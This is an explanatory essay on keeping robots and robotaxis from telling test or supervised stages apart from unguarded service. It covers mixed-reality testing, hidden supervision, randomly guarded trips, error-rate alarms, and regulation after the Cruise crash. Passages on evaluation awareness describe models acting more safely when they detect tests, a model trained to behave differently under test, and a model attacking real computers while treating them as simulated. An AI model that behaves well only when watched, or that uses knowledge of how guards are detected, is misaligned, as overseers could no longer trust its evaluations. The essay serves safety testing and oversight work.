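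More realistic simulators make tests harder to recognise, and they also make a robot more likely to mistake real operation for a test. Anthropic points out that security exercises often contain realistic details, so a target that looks real is not clear evidence that a model has left the exercise. Similarly, a robot that has practised in a near-perfect copy of a street cannot tell from how the real street looks that the people on it can be hurt.

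## How can stages be made harder to tell apart while the guard stays in place?

Designers can change what the robot observes without changing what protects people. A safety driver protects a pedestrian by braking, so engineers can disconnect the seat sensor from the driving software without making the pedestrian any less safe. European regulators applied the same idea to diesel cars when they moved the measuring equipment onto ordinary roads. For robots, this idea leads to four methods.

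| Method | Cues it removes | Guard that remains | Use with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same software, settings and routines throughout | Test-mode flags, version changes, special procedures | The one each stage already has | Partly in use |
| Mixed-reality testing | Dummies, moving platforms, artificial streets | Closed course and safety driver; the people in danger are simulated | In use |
| Supervision outside the robot's inputs | Seat signals, driver's weight, reactions to an empty seat | Remote supervisor or following car | In use, but for other reasons |
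| Guarded and unguarded trips mixed at random | The date on which the guard disappears | A guard on a slowly falling share of trips | Proposal |

### The same software and routines in every stage

Many of the cues that reveal the stage are side effects of how engineers work. A test version of the software might write longer logs and respond a few milliseconds later. The public service might load a different map, and only the empty cars might contact remote staff for help. A developer can remove these cues by using the same software version, settings and routines at every stage. Anything that has to differ, such as the crew's display or the database that stores the results, stays outside the driving software. The brakes and the safety driver don't depend on these cues, so removing them doesn't weaken the guard.

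Hiding the differences between stages makes the work slower and more expensive. Cars in public service have to record as much as test cars do, and supervised cars have to wait for remote advice except in emergencies. That exception leaves a small cue to which stage a car is in.

Even if developers learn most between stages, they can fix known faults promptly without changing the software and the guard at the same time. They can install the upgrade in guarded cars, build up a new record, and only then remove the guard. Nuro changed both at once, but the cars that still carry operators in Houston could help separate the effects of the two changes if they run the same software version as the empty ones.

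Waabi already runs its complete driving software both in simulation and on its trucks. The routines around the software may still differ, such as who resets the truck after a problem or how often it restarts.

### How simulated people enter a real drive

In mixed-reality testing, a computer adds simulated people and vehicles to what a real car senses. This removes the need for the foam dummies and motorised platforms that would otherwise show the car it is on a closed course. In Tech Brew's *How Waabi is combining reality and simulations to test AVs* (2025), Waabi's founder, Raquel Urtasun, compared this to fitting a self-driving truck with augmented-reality goggles.

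*Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) describes the process for a small electric car. Engineers first write a scene, such as a pedestrian stepping out when the car reaches a certain point. As the car drives, the program uses precise satellite positioning to find the camera's location and direction, then calculates where the pedestrian should appear in the image. It estimates the sunlight from the time, place and weather, shades the figure to match, and adds a shadow on the road. It also compares the pedestrian's distance with the distances the stereo camera measures, so that a real parked van hides her legs if she is behind it. The driving software receives the finished image, the real car brakes or fails to brake, and its new position determines the next image.

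Because the tyres and brakes are real, the test includes physical effects that a simulator might miss, such as a skid on a wet road. It can also be much harsher than any test that could be run with volunteers. Shen and colleagues ran 40 variations of dangerous scenes with two driving programs, one built from separate modules and one that had learned from human drivers. The modular program hit a jaywalker in 12.5% of runs and the learned one in 87.5%. When an obstacle hid the jaywalker at first, the modular program had collisions in 96% of runs and the learned one in 58%.

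If a car also uses lidar, engineers have to alter the laser returns to match the altered camera images. Urtasun (2025), in *The ultimate driving test for AI*, reports that Waabi alters both lidar and camera data within a few milliseconds on the truck's own computer, and that it had used the method for more than two years. She also claims that the software takes the mixed world for reality. The software's reactions can't establish this, because it could react the same way to inputs it can tell apart. Training a classifier to distinguish altered recordings from unaltered ones would be a better check.

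Research groups are building similar systems. *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) joins a driving simulator to small physical robots. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) links three real vehicles on a test track to a simulated copy of the track, but its developers are still working on a numerical measure of how closely the two agree.

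### The Nature study

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, Nature, 2023) used mixed reality to estimate a real car's crash rate. The researchers drove a Lincoln running Autoware around two tracks in Michigan, one a 4-kilometre highway loop and the other Mcity's urban streets. A traffic simulator controlled virtual vehicles around the car. Roadside radios sent these vehicles' positions to the car and the car's position to the simulator, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The researchers also drew the virtual vehicles into the car's camera images.

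Normal traffic, real or simulated, produces crashes too rarely for a short test. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to choose when a simulated driver should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, the simulated drivers behaved normally. Such a network is hard to train because almost all traffic data has nothing to do with crashes. The researchers removed the moments when no nearby driver's manoeuvre could change the risk much, and joined up what remained. In one experiment this discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, whereas one trained on all the data made no progress.

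The calculation then corrects for the aggressive traffic with the kind of weighting that Mcity's Driving Intelligence Test uses:

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ (probability of the crash sequence in ordinary traffic ÷ its probability in the test)

The sum covers the crashes in n tests. If simulated drivers cut in at one opportunity in 10 and real drivers at one in 10,000, a crash that depends on one such move counts as a thousandth of a crash. With this weighting, the average is correct for ordinary traffic, provided the test can produce every sequence that could end in a crash.

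The estimates reached a precision of about 30%, at 90% confidence, after 156 tests on the highway loop and 117 at Mcity. Feng and colleagues calculated that the same precision in ordinary traffic would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests respectively, more than 100,000 times as many.

Part of that speed-up comes from using simpler traffic models on the tracks. The researchers had fitted their full models to recordings of real drivers, but testing with those would still have required about 10,000 laps, too many for a university team. In simulations with the full models, the speed-up was still very large, usually between 1,500 and 2,300 times. But the track experiment provides stronger evidence that the equipment works than it does that 156 laps can establish how safe a car would be on a real motorway.

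The speed-up also makes the test easier to recognise. In one simulated highway experiment, 0.32% of 400-metre drives ended in a crash, about 20,000 times the rate in ordinary traffic. A single drive might look normal, because the simulated drivers mostly behave normally, but a record of several hundred drives would not. Developers could clear the software's memory between drives, or add uneventful driving, as Alt added household tasks before each hazard in SayDo, though every extra mile reduces the speed-up.

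### When the car reacts to something that isn't there

The main objection to mixed-reality testing is that simulated objects can endanger real people. A real car that brakes or swerves to avoid a simulated child can hit someone, and a simulated van can hide a real cyclist from the software. This is a good reason to keep the method off public roads.

Shen and colleagues kept people away with cones and tape. A safety driver sat at the wheel throughout, and another team member kept watch outside. The car could not exceed 25 miles per hour, and the two programs controlled only its speed along a planned path, so a phantom could make it stop but not swerve.

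Those precautions would rule out many useful tests, including any in which the car should steer around an obstacle. For those tests, engineers can leave a wide empty margin beside the path and give the safety driver and an independent emergency brake the unaltered view. The brake would then respond to the real cyclist even if the driving software could not detect her. The program that inserts objects could also check the raw sensor data and cancel the scene if anything real entered the area.

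Delay is a smaller problem. A car at 25 miles per hour moves 37 centimetres in 33 milliseconds, and almost a metre at 65 miles per hour, so a simulated vehicle can appear slightly out of place. If image processing adds a delay only during tests, the delay is also a cue that the car is being tested. Engineers could remove this cue by running the insertion program in every stage, even when it has nothing to insert. But the car in public service would then depend on an extra program between its cameras and driving software, where a fault or an intruder could be fatal. Adding an equal, fixed delay through a simpler component would be safer, though it would slightly slow the car's reactions in every stage.

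The method is in regular use on test tracks. Waabi uses it for its trucks, the X-62A fighter flew its first learned manoeuvres against simulated opponents, and Mcity announced that outside researchers would be able to run such tests remotely. These programmes adopted the method to make dangerous tests safe and cheap, and it has had the side effect of making the stage harder to recognise.

### Supervision that the robot does not sense

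Replacing the safety driver with a remote supervisor removes the driver's effects on the seat sensor, the car's weight and the behaviour of people outside. If the supervisor watches the whole trip and has a stop command that goes straight to the brakes, the driving software receives nothing from the supervisor until the car slows down. The video link should run the same way on unwatched trips, because differences in network traffic or computer load could otherwise reveal to the software whether anyone is watching.

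This guard is slower than a driver in the seat. Suppose both people react equally fast, but the video and the stop command together add 0.2 seconds. The car travels an extra 2.2 metres at 25 miles per hour and 5.8 metres at 65, enough to turn a near miss into a collision. A lost connection removes the guard unless the car stops by itself, and stopping in a fast lane creates a new danger.

Evidence on real systems is limited. SAE International's 2020 guidance leaves out remote fallback drivers, and Cruise's remote staff did not watch continuously, so their record provides little evidence about emergency braking. Feng and colleagues measured the 33-millisecond delay for short messages on a track with its own radio equipment. Video over a public mobile network would probably take longer, and its worst delays would matter more than its average.

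A following car has a shorter and more reliable link, and the people in it can see the road directly. But they see it from behind, and the robot itself may hide a pedestrian from them. The robot's rear cameras also record the following car. An escort that stays at the same distance for an hour is an obvious cue, so the developer would have to vary the vehicle and the distance, or have similar cars follow some unguarded trips too. The cost of a second car and crew on every supervised trip also limits this method to small fleets.

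Replacing a safety driver with a slower guard, such as a remote supervisor, arguably breaks the principle of leaving protection alone. Developers can address this by testing the supervisor while the driver is still in the car. The supervisor issues stop commands, the car records them without acting on them, and the driver remains responsible. Engineers then work out which commands would have arrived in time. To show with 95% confidence that the supervisor catches at least 95% of dangerous errors, they would need it to catch 59 in a row. A good car makes too few errors on the road for this test, but engineers could stage faults on a closed course.

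Robotaxi companies already use remote staff and following cars, mainly to help stranded vehicles or reassure regulators. Using them to hide the guard from the driving software is still a proposal. Waabi and, in Las Vegas, Nuro have already taken the simpler step of completing runs with nobody on board on a closed course before attempting them on public roads, so an empty cab no longer occurs only in the final stage.

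### Mixing guarded and unguarded trips

If the whole fleet lost its guards on one day, the date would reveal the stage even if every trip looked the same. Overlapping the stages removes that cue. Before each trip, a computer outside the car randomly assigns the trip to guarded or unguarded operation. The guarded share, q, starts near 1 and falls slowly as the record grows.

The developer has to assign supervision separately for each trip, because a car that always drove unguarded could learn this from experience if its software kept a memory. The assignment also can't depend on the route, the weather or the hour, or a difficult junction at night would suggest that somebody was watching. Remote supervision suits this well because the developer can staff the desk for one trip and leave it empty for the next, whereas a safety driver would have to get in and out of the car.

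Suppose that guarded and unguarded trips look alike to the software and that the guard stops every dangerous error on a guarded trip. The software is then equally likely to make an error on either kind of trip, and the first error falls on a guarded one with probability q. The chance that exactly k errors happen without a guard before one is caught is (1 − q)ᵏq, so the expected number is

(1 − q)/q

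The developer should expect 0.05 unguarded errors before catching one if 95% of trips are guarded, and 4 if only 20% are. The error rate doesn't affect these numbers, though if errors are ten times rarer, the first catch takes ten times as long.

The formula assumes that the developer learns only from errors that the guard catches. That may be true of a warehouse robot that weakens a shelf without anyone noticing, but a car crash is hard to overlook. If the developer halts the fleet after the first dangerous error, whether or not the guard catches it, the expected number of crashes is only 1 − q. That is 0.05 with 95% guarded and 0.8 with 20%.

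If the guard catches only a fraction c of the errors on guarded trips, it catches a fraction qc of all errors. The expected number of errors that get through before the first catch is then (1 − qc)/(qc). The table gives this number for three guards. Its last column is for the hypothetical car that makes 100 times as many dangerous errors without a guard as with one.

| Share of trips guarded | Perfect guard | Guard catches 95% | Guard catches 50% | Perfect guard, but 100 times as many errors when unguarded |
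|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.5 | 25 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.1 | 3 | 100 |
| 20% | 4 | 4.3 | 9 | 400 |

A small weakness in the guard matters most at the start, when nearly every trip is guarded. At that stage, a 5% miss rate doubles the number of errors that get through. Later, most of the danger comes from unguarded trips, so improving the guard on the others helps little.

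Random assignment fails if the system errs only when it recognises that the guard is absent. The guard then never catches an error, however many trips it covers, and the first error will happen on an unguarded trip. Random assignment therefore protects people only to the extent that the other methods have made guarded and unguarded trips look alike.

Guarded and unguarded trips can be similar enough without being identical. If no sequence of inputs is more than k times as likely on an unguarded trip as on a guarded one, the software's error rate without a guard is at most k times its rate with one, because the same software responds to the same inputs. If the guard catches every error and q is the fraction of trips that are guarded, the expected number of unguarded errors before the guard first catches one is at most k(1 − q)/q. For k = 1.5, that limit is 0.08 when 95% of trips are guarded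 and 6 when 20% are.

Limiting k is a more useful target than lowering an observer's average accuracy. A sign that occurs on one unguarded trip in 1,000 and never on a guarded one barely changes the average, but it makes k infinite. Nobody can calculate k for camera images, but engineers can examine the trips about which a classifier is most confident and remove whatever revealed whether the guard was present.

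Random assignment also gives the developer a fair comparison, because guarded and unguarded trips have the same software, weather and traffic. A difference in behaviour would suggest that the guard's presence affects it. Dangerous errors are too rare to compare directly, but the developer can compare hard braking, which is common. If cars brake hard on 10% of guarded trips and 12% of unguarded ones, the developer would need about 3,800 trips of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 95% of trips are guarded, the developer would need about 43,000 in total, including some 2,200 unguarded ones.

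The scheme deliberately sends out some cars without a guard while guards are available, which people may object to. Every developer who launches an unsupervised service eventually does the same, usually for the whole fleet in one area, and a slow reduction puts fewer people at risk before a hidden problem appears. It also costs more, since the developer must pay trained supervisors for months after it believes the car no longer needs them. Passengers should know what protection they have on a given trip, so engineers would have to keep cabin audio and video from the driving software, which could otherwise detect from passengers whether a guard is present.

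The stages overlapped in Tesla's mixed fleet in Austin, but the monitors sat in plain view. No robot developer appears to have assigned trips to stages at random and hidden the assignment from the machine.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports already mix simulated dangers into real work. With threat image projection, an X-ray machine occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. When the security screener reports a threat, the system shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again with the fake threat removed, so every real bag is still inspected. Many countries require the system, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

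Performance on the fictional threats predicts performance on real objects. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport, where the system aimed to add a threat to 2.9% of bags. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners one standard deviation above average on the fictional threats had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

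Screeners still found a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the fictional threats, so the fictional threats overstated how well they detected real ones. Auditors may have hidden their items unusually well, but some projections are also easy to recognise as artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 8% for threats projected into bags and 65% for threats among loose items in a tray. In preliminary interviews, none of nine screeners had noticed a delay or computer noise that gave a projection away.

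In a follow-up study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) measured how much these flaws matter by having 83 other screeners search the same images with and without the threats. When a threat lay at an unnatural angle to the objects around it, screeners were about 6.5 percentage points less likely to miss it. Nearly one image in six had this flaw, and without it the airport's overall miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe, made no measurable difference. A visible cue can therefore have little or no effect on the result, which supports measuring each cue's influence before spending money to remove it.

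Projection may also make screeners better at finding real threats. People miss rare targets far more often than common ones. In an artificial baggage task that *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites, cutting the share of bags with a threat from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the real trials contained a T, and the students found more of them when the experimenters added 50 extra trials with feedback. About half the students got extra trials that were scattered through the task and always contained a T, while the rest got them in a single block, with a T in half of them. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, participants improved mainly at finding the kind that appeared more often in the extra trials.

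The benefit does not always appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier remedy, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms, though Becker and colleagues saw no such increase.

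The extra trials should be better at measuring a robot's performance than at keeping it vigilant. Becker and colleagues concluded that they improve vigilance by making targets seem more common, but a driving network that doesn't learn or keep a memory between trips has no such impression to change. In a robot that does keep a memory, feedback could do harm. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they're told the system added nothing to it, and a robot that could tell when a test had ended might learn a similar habit.

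Projecting hazards into a robotaxi's view in public traffic would also be much more dangerous than projecting them into luggage, because the car would brake in front of real vehicles to avoid a fictional child, while a screener who sees a fictional bomb only presses a button. A developer could instead send the altered images to a second copy of the driving software in shadow mode, while the first copy drives on the real ones. This would show whether the software starts to brake for a child during an ordinary trip. The test would be valid only for the first moments, because the car itself would not brake for the child, and the second copy would soon receive speed readings that contradicted its commands.

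## Which boundaries cannot be hidden, and how should the last step be taken?

A developer cannot fully hide from a robot that it has moved from a place where its mistakes are harmless to one where they can injure people. It can hide much of the difference between supervised and unsupervised driving on the same streets, but safety drivers, firefighters and regulators still need to know when a vehicle is unsupervised, and a company that wants an unsupervised service must eventually remove the supervision. The last step should therefore rely on limits and checks that protect people whether or not the robot recognises which stage it is in.

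### Why a safe test differs from useful work

AI safety researchers call the underlying problem the safe-to-dangerous shift. Developers test a system because they don't yet trust it, so the test has to limit the damage it could do. In service, the system needs some power to do damage, because a software agent needs access to real computers and a delivery robot has to move among real people. The same action can therefore have different consequences in the test and in service. If the system can observe those consequences, they give it an inherent cue to whether it is being tested.

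The shift also makes recognisability harder to measure, so some researchers propose using trusted people in place of the AI system. Their post, *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, also describes easier substitutes. Training a classifier on the opening prompts alone is completely safe but reveals little. Running an older, already released model through both settings reveals more and adds only a little risk, because the developer has already accepted the risk of that model's public use.

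Robot developers could borrow the second idea. Before a new version drives unguarded for the first time, a company whose robotaxis already drive unguarded can compare logs of the existing version's unguarded trips with logs of its guarded trips.

Even with a good measurement, a system's good behaviour in tests is not evidence of how it will behave in situations where it can tell that nobody is guarding it. The post accepts that its method cannot rule out a system that behaves well only until deployment.

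### How far the argument applies to a road

The argument applies fully to a simulator, where no action can injure anyone, and almost fully to a closed course, where no member of the public is present. A supervised public road is already dangerous, because pedestrians are present and the safety driver can miss errors. Removing the driver makes harm more likely. If the driver catches 95% of dangerous errors, 5% of them lead to a crash, compared with all of them when no driver is aboard.

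A car cannot sense that likelihood directly. If the guard never intervenes needlessly, then on a trip without a dangerous error, every steering and braking command has the same effect as it would on an unguarded trip. At one dangerous error per 10,000 miles and ten miles per trip, about 999 trips in 1,000 have no such error. A software agent gets far more chances to notice a difference, because each command it runs returns a result that may look real or artificial.

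Assigning guards to trips at random takes advantage of this. Once designers have removed the incidental cues, the car receives the same inputs on guarded and unguarded trips until a guard intervenes, which considerably weakens the safe-to-dangerous argument. But the guarded share has to fall if the company wants an unsupervised service, and this makes it easier to guess which trips are unguarded. If half the trips are guarded, an observer with no cues can expect to be right only half the time, but if 5% are guarded, the observer can be right 95% of the time by always answering "unguarded".

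That guess affects the driving only if information about the share reaches the software. A fixed network with no memory and identical inputs will drive the same way whatever the share is. The information could come from stored records of takeovers, or from retraining on recent logs in which interventions have become rare. A general-purpose AI model could also learn from news reports that a city's robotaxis no longer carry drivers.

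Guarding a smaller share of trips also protects fewer people. With a perfect guard on 5% of trips, the developer should expect 19 unguarded errors before the guard catches one. At that level, the guarded trips are useful mainly for comparison with the unguarded ones, and keeping them permanently would mean supervising about five cars in every hundred.

### People who need to see the boundary

A safety driver has to know at every moment whether the software is steering. If the software has handed back control and the driver hasn't noticed, nobody is driving. A firefighter who finds a robotaxi across the station entrance needs to know whether to speak to someone inside or call a remote operator. Passengers need to know who, if anyone, can stop the car.

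Regulators need to count miles with and without a driver separately to calculate an error rate for each stage. California also publishes the names of the companies that may test without a driver. Keeping those permits secret might make the driverless stage slightly harder for an AI model to recognise, but residents would lose the chance to object to tests on their streets.

Most of this information can go to people without passing through the robot. For example, a company can give the fire service a live list of which cars have drivers. A sign on the roof would not hide the information from the robot as well, because passers-by would react to it and the cameras would record their reactions.

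The robot may need to know whether it can get help. A car that cannot identify an object in its lane should stop and ask a remote assistant, if one can answer. If the connection has failed, the car should find a safe place to stop without help. Designers can tell the software whether help is available without revealing whether anybody is watching the trip, provided the assistance service works the same way on guarded and unguarded trips.

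### Whether to tell an AI system the truth

Disconnecting a seat sensor from a driving network is not deception in the ordinary sense. Honesty is a harder question when a general-purpose model controls the robot, because developers can give the model a false written account of its situation.

Igor Ivanov, who has designed tests that models could not tell from real use, defends concealment. He argues that tests are informative about ordinary behaviour only if models cannot tell them from real use. If models come to suspect a test during real use as a result, he considers that "an acceptable byproduct". Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported supporting evidence that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it. A model that recognises a test would therefore look safer than it is.

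Developers may be able to get a similar result without showing the model anything false. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a language model that researchers trained to behave differently under test. For example, it added type hints (notes about the kind of data a program handles) to its code only during tests. When the researchers shifted the model's internal activations during a test, it acted as if it were deployed. Robot developers could try this in a simulator, though it may not work on a model whose habits, unlike this one's, are unknown.

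Lukas Finnveden argues for limited honesty in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*. Developers may want to make deals with AI systems, for example by paying one to reveal that its goals differ from theirs. A system that has been through many invented scenarios would have good reason to doubt the offer. Finnveden therefore proposes that developers never deceive AI systems about such deals, that they reserve a special phrase for statements that are always true, and that they compensate systems that lose out by helping them.

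Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns the reserved phrase into a pair of markers governed by company rules. Only designated staff could use the markers, the company would filter them out of everyone else's messages, and a compliance officer would review every use each quarter. The draft makes exceptions for the text a model first learns from and for some models trained not to trust the markers. Anthropic takes a broader approach in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, and hopes they will see the document as an "honest and sincere attempt to help Claude understand its situation". Some philosophers also object to concealment on moral grounds, arguing that if an AI system has interests of its own, deceiving it on a large scale may wrong it, even when the purpose is safety.

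Finnveden and Forethought would still allow realistic tests with invented details. Finnveden also suggests that developers could compromise by telling a model that some of what it has seen is false, but not which parts. He thinks this would keep most of the safety benefit, and he would no longer call it deception.

The compromise fits random guarding well. A developer could truthfully tell a robot's controlling model that a person supervises some of its trips and that it will not learn which. The developer should not create the same doubt about whether the people around the robot are real. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real computers while describing them as simulated in its reasoning, so a model's suspicion that real use is a test is a more serious byproduct than Ivanov suggests, at least for a machine that can run someone over. An instruction to treat every person as real avoids this problem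 without making a false claim, and it remains the right rule in a mixed-reality test.

### Limits that work even if the robot recognises the stage

A small fleet does less damage before anyone understands a problem. While a company investigates an unexpected rise in errors, 100 cars that keep driving will have about 20 times as many crashes as five would.

A speed limit reduces the harm from each crash. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 25 miles per hour it has about one-seventh of the energy it has at 65. Limiting where the car may drive can keep it away from schools, crowded junctions and fire stations. Both limits are most dependable when a separate, simpler controller enforces them, because then a fault in the driving network cannot override them.

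Permanent remote help is too slow to prevent most collisions, but it can stop a car from causing more harm afterwards if the car must wait for a person's approval before moving again.

These limits can also become cues. If a company imposes a 25-mile-per-hour limit on the day the safety driver leaves, the speed readings will reveal the change of stage, and the supervised record from faster roads will be harder to compare with the new one. The company can avoid both problems by driving its last supervised miles under the limits it plans to use afterwards. When it later raises the speed limit, it can bring the safety driver back for the first trips at the higher speed, so that the car drives without one only in conditions it has already met.

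### Comparing error rates before and after the driver leaves

Since nobody can be sure that a supervised error rate will carry over, developers need to look for a change after the transition. Suppose a car made one dangerous error per 10,000 miles under supervision. Over the next 90,000 miles, the developer should expect nine errors if nothing has changed. The actual number will vary by chance. If errors occur independently at a steady rate, the probability of exactly k errors when m are expected is

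P(k) = e^(−m) mᵏ / k!

The developer could decide in advance to sound an alarm at 15 or more errors. Adding up the probabilities of those error counts gives the chance of an alarm for different changes in the true error rate.

| True error rate after the driver leaves | Expected errors in 90,000 miles | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 9 | 4% |
| 1.5 times as high | 13.5 | 38% |
| Twice as high | 18 | 79% |
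| Three times as high | 27 | over 99% |

The alarm is good at catching a doubling of the rate but poor at catching much smaller increases. This also depends on the developer knowing the supervised rate exactly. If the developer estimates that rate from only 90,000 supervised miles, the chance of detecting a doubling falls to roughly 50% for a similar rate of false alarms. And if the developer repeats the check on each new 90,000 miles, an unchanged car has about a 40% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in 12 checks.

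A more serious difficulty is that without a guard, a dangerous error is a crash, so this check would involve nine crashes even if nothing had gone wrong. A car with that error rate should not be launched, and a car with one error per million miles would need nine million miles for the same check, which would take 100 cars nearly two years.

A very large change can be detected much sooner. For the hypothetical car whose error rate rises a hundredfold, from one per million miles to one per 10,000, the developer could set an alarm to go off at the second error. The changed car would set it off after 20,000 miles on average, and an unchanged car would do so in only 0.4% of 90,000-mile periods. To find smaller changes, the developer has to count more common events that tend to precede crashes, such as hard braking or passing too close to a cyclist.

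The chosen event has to mean the same thing in both stages. Takeovers by a safety driver don't work because they can't happen once the driver is gone. Long stops may become more common with no driver to move the car, even if the software drives exactly as before. The distance the car keeps from other vehicles is a better choice, provided the developer compares similar streets and traffic.

### How California returned Cruise to an earlier stage

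On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. According to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023), the robotaxi braked hard and stopped, then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. It travelled about 20 feet and reached seven miles per hour before stopping again.

Supervised driving would probably have given little warning of this failure, because a safety driver would normally take control after a collision. The failure could happen without the vehicle recognizing which stage of deployment it was in.

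The day after the crash, Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the first stop and did not tell them that the car had moved again. The department learned of the movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Eleven days later, it suspended Cruise's permits to offer the service and to test without a driver. The car in the crash was operating under the service permit, but officials reasoned that Cruise's driverless test cars might respond just as badly.

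California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) left the company's permit to test with a safety driver in force, in effect returning Cruise to an earlier stage with no fixed date for moving up again. The DMV took 22 days to impose the suspension, partly because of the missing footage. In the order, it said that Cruise's omission had hindered its ability to evaluate the cars' safety. An error-rate check has the same weakness if the company being checked supplies all the data, so regulators need other sources, such as police reports and direct access to recordings.

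### San Francisco's proposal for reversible stages

San Francisco had already asked the state to require safety standards before robotaxis expanded, and to let them expand in steps, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023), published on the day of the suspension. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, proposed what those steps could be in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025). The proposal's numerical standards are placeholders.

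| Stage | Cars per 250,000 residents | Hours | Main area | Top speed | Miles needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | 100 | All | Few or no limits | 65 mph | None |
| Driverless pilot, no fares | 50 | Evening | Quiet residential districts | 25 mph | 2 million with a safety driver |
| Commercial 1 | 100 | Evening | Quiet residential districts | 25 mph | 1 million driverless |
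| Commercial 2 | 500 | Midday and evening | Outside the urban core | 35 mph | 2 million driverless |
| Commercial 3 | 1,000 | All | Few or no limits | 65 mph | 5 million driverless |

At each stage, the company would have to stay within set rates for collisions, injuries, deaths, long stops and obstruction of emergency crews. It would publicly report, for each car and month, the miles driven with a safety driver and the miles driven without one. If the company missed a standard, the regulator could place it on provisional status, send it back a stage or revoke its permit, and would have to justify the choice in writing.

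SFCTA tested the scheme on invented data for a fictional company, Omicron. After 22 months of supervised testing, Omicron starts its driverless pilot and has one minor collision in its first 309,000 driverless miles. That is a rate of 324 collisions per 100 million miles, well above the placeholder limit of 132. Omicron goes on provisional status and must report a falling rate each quarter, which it does by driving further without another collision. By the following May, its rate is back within the limit.

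One collision is weak evidence that a car is unsafe, because a company whose true collision rate was exactly at the limit would still have about a 34% chance of at least one collision in that distance. Yet a single collision at any point in the first 750,000 miles would breach the standard. A trigger this sensitive makes sense only if the first response is mild, as provisional status is. SFCTA describes the aim as managing risk and leaves statistical proof of safety for later.

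Under the scheme, cars that could travel at 65 miles per hour at any time of day with a driver aboard must keep to 25 in the evening once the driver leaves. These limits protect people, but they also make the driverless stage easy to recognise and the supervised and driverless records hard to compare. Requiring some of the two million supervised miles to be driven under the pilot's limits would help. Omicron also keeps part of its fleet in supervised testing during the pilot, so the two groups could be compared if they drove in similar conditions. It stops supervised testing in its first commercial stage, just as the driverless fleet grows.

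Omicron never has to go back a stage, so the example doesn't show how a company that did would advance again. Because the required mileages are cumulative, a company that returned to supervised testing would already have enough supervised miles to leave it, unless the regulator reset the count. More clean miles with a driver aboard would not be enough, because the first supervised record did not predict the problem. Before withdrawing the guard again, the regulator should ask the company to explain why the error rate changed and to demonstrate the repair on a closed course with the driver's seat empty.
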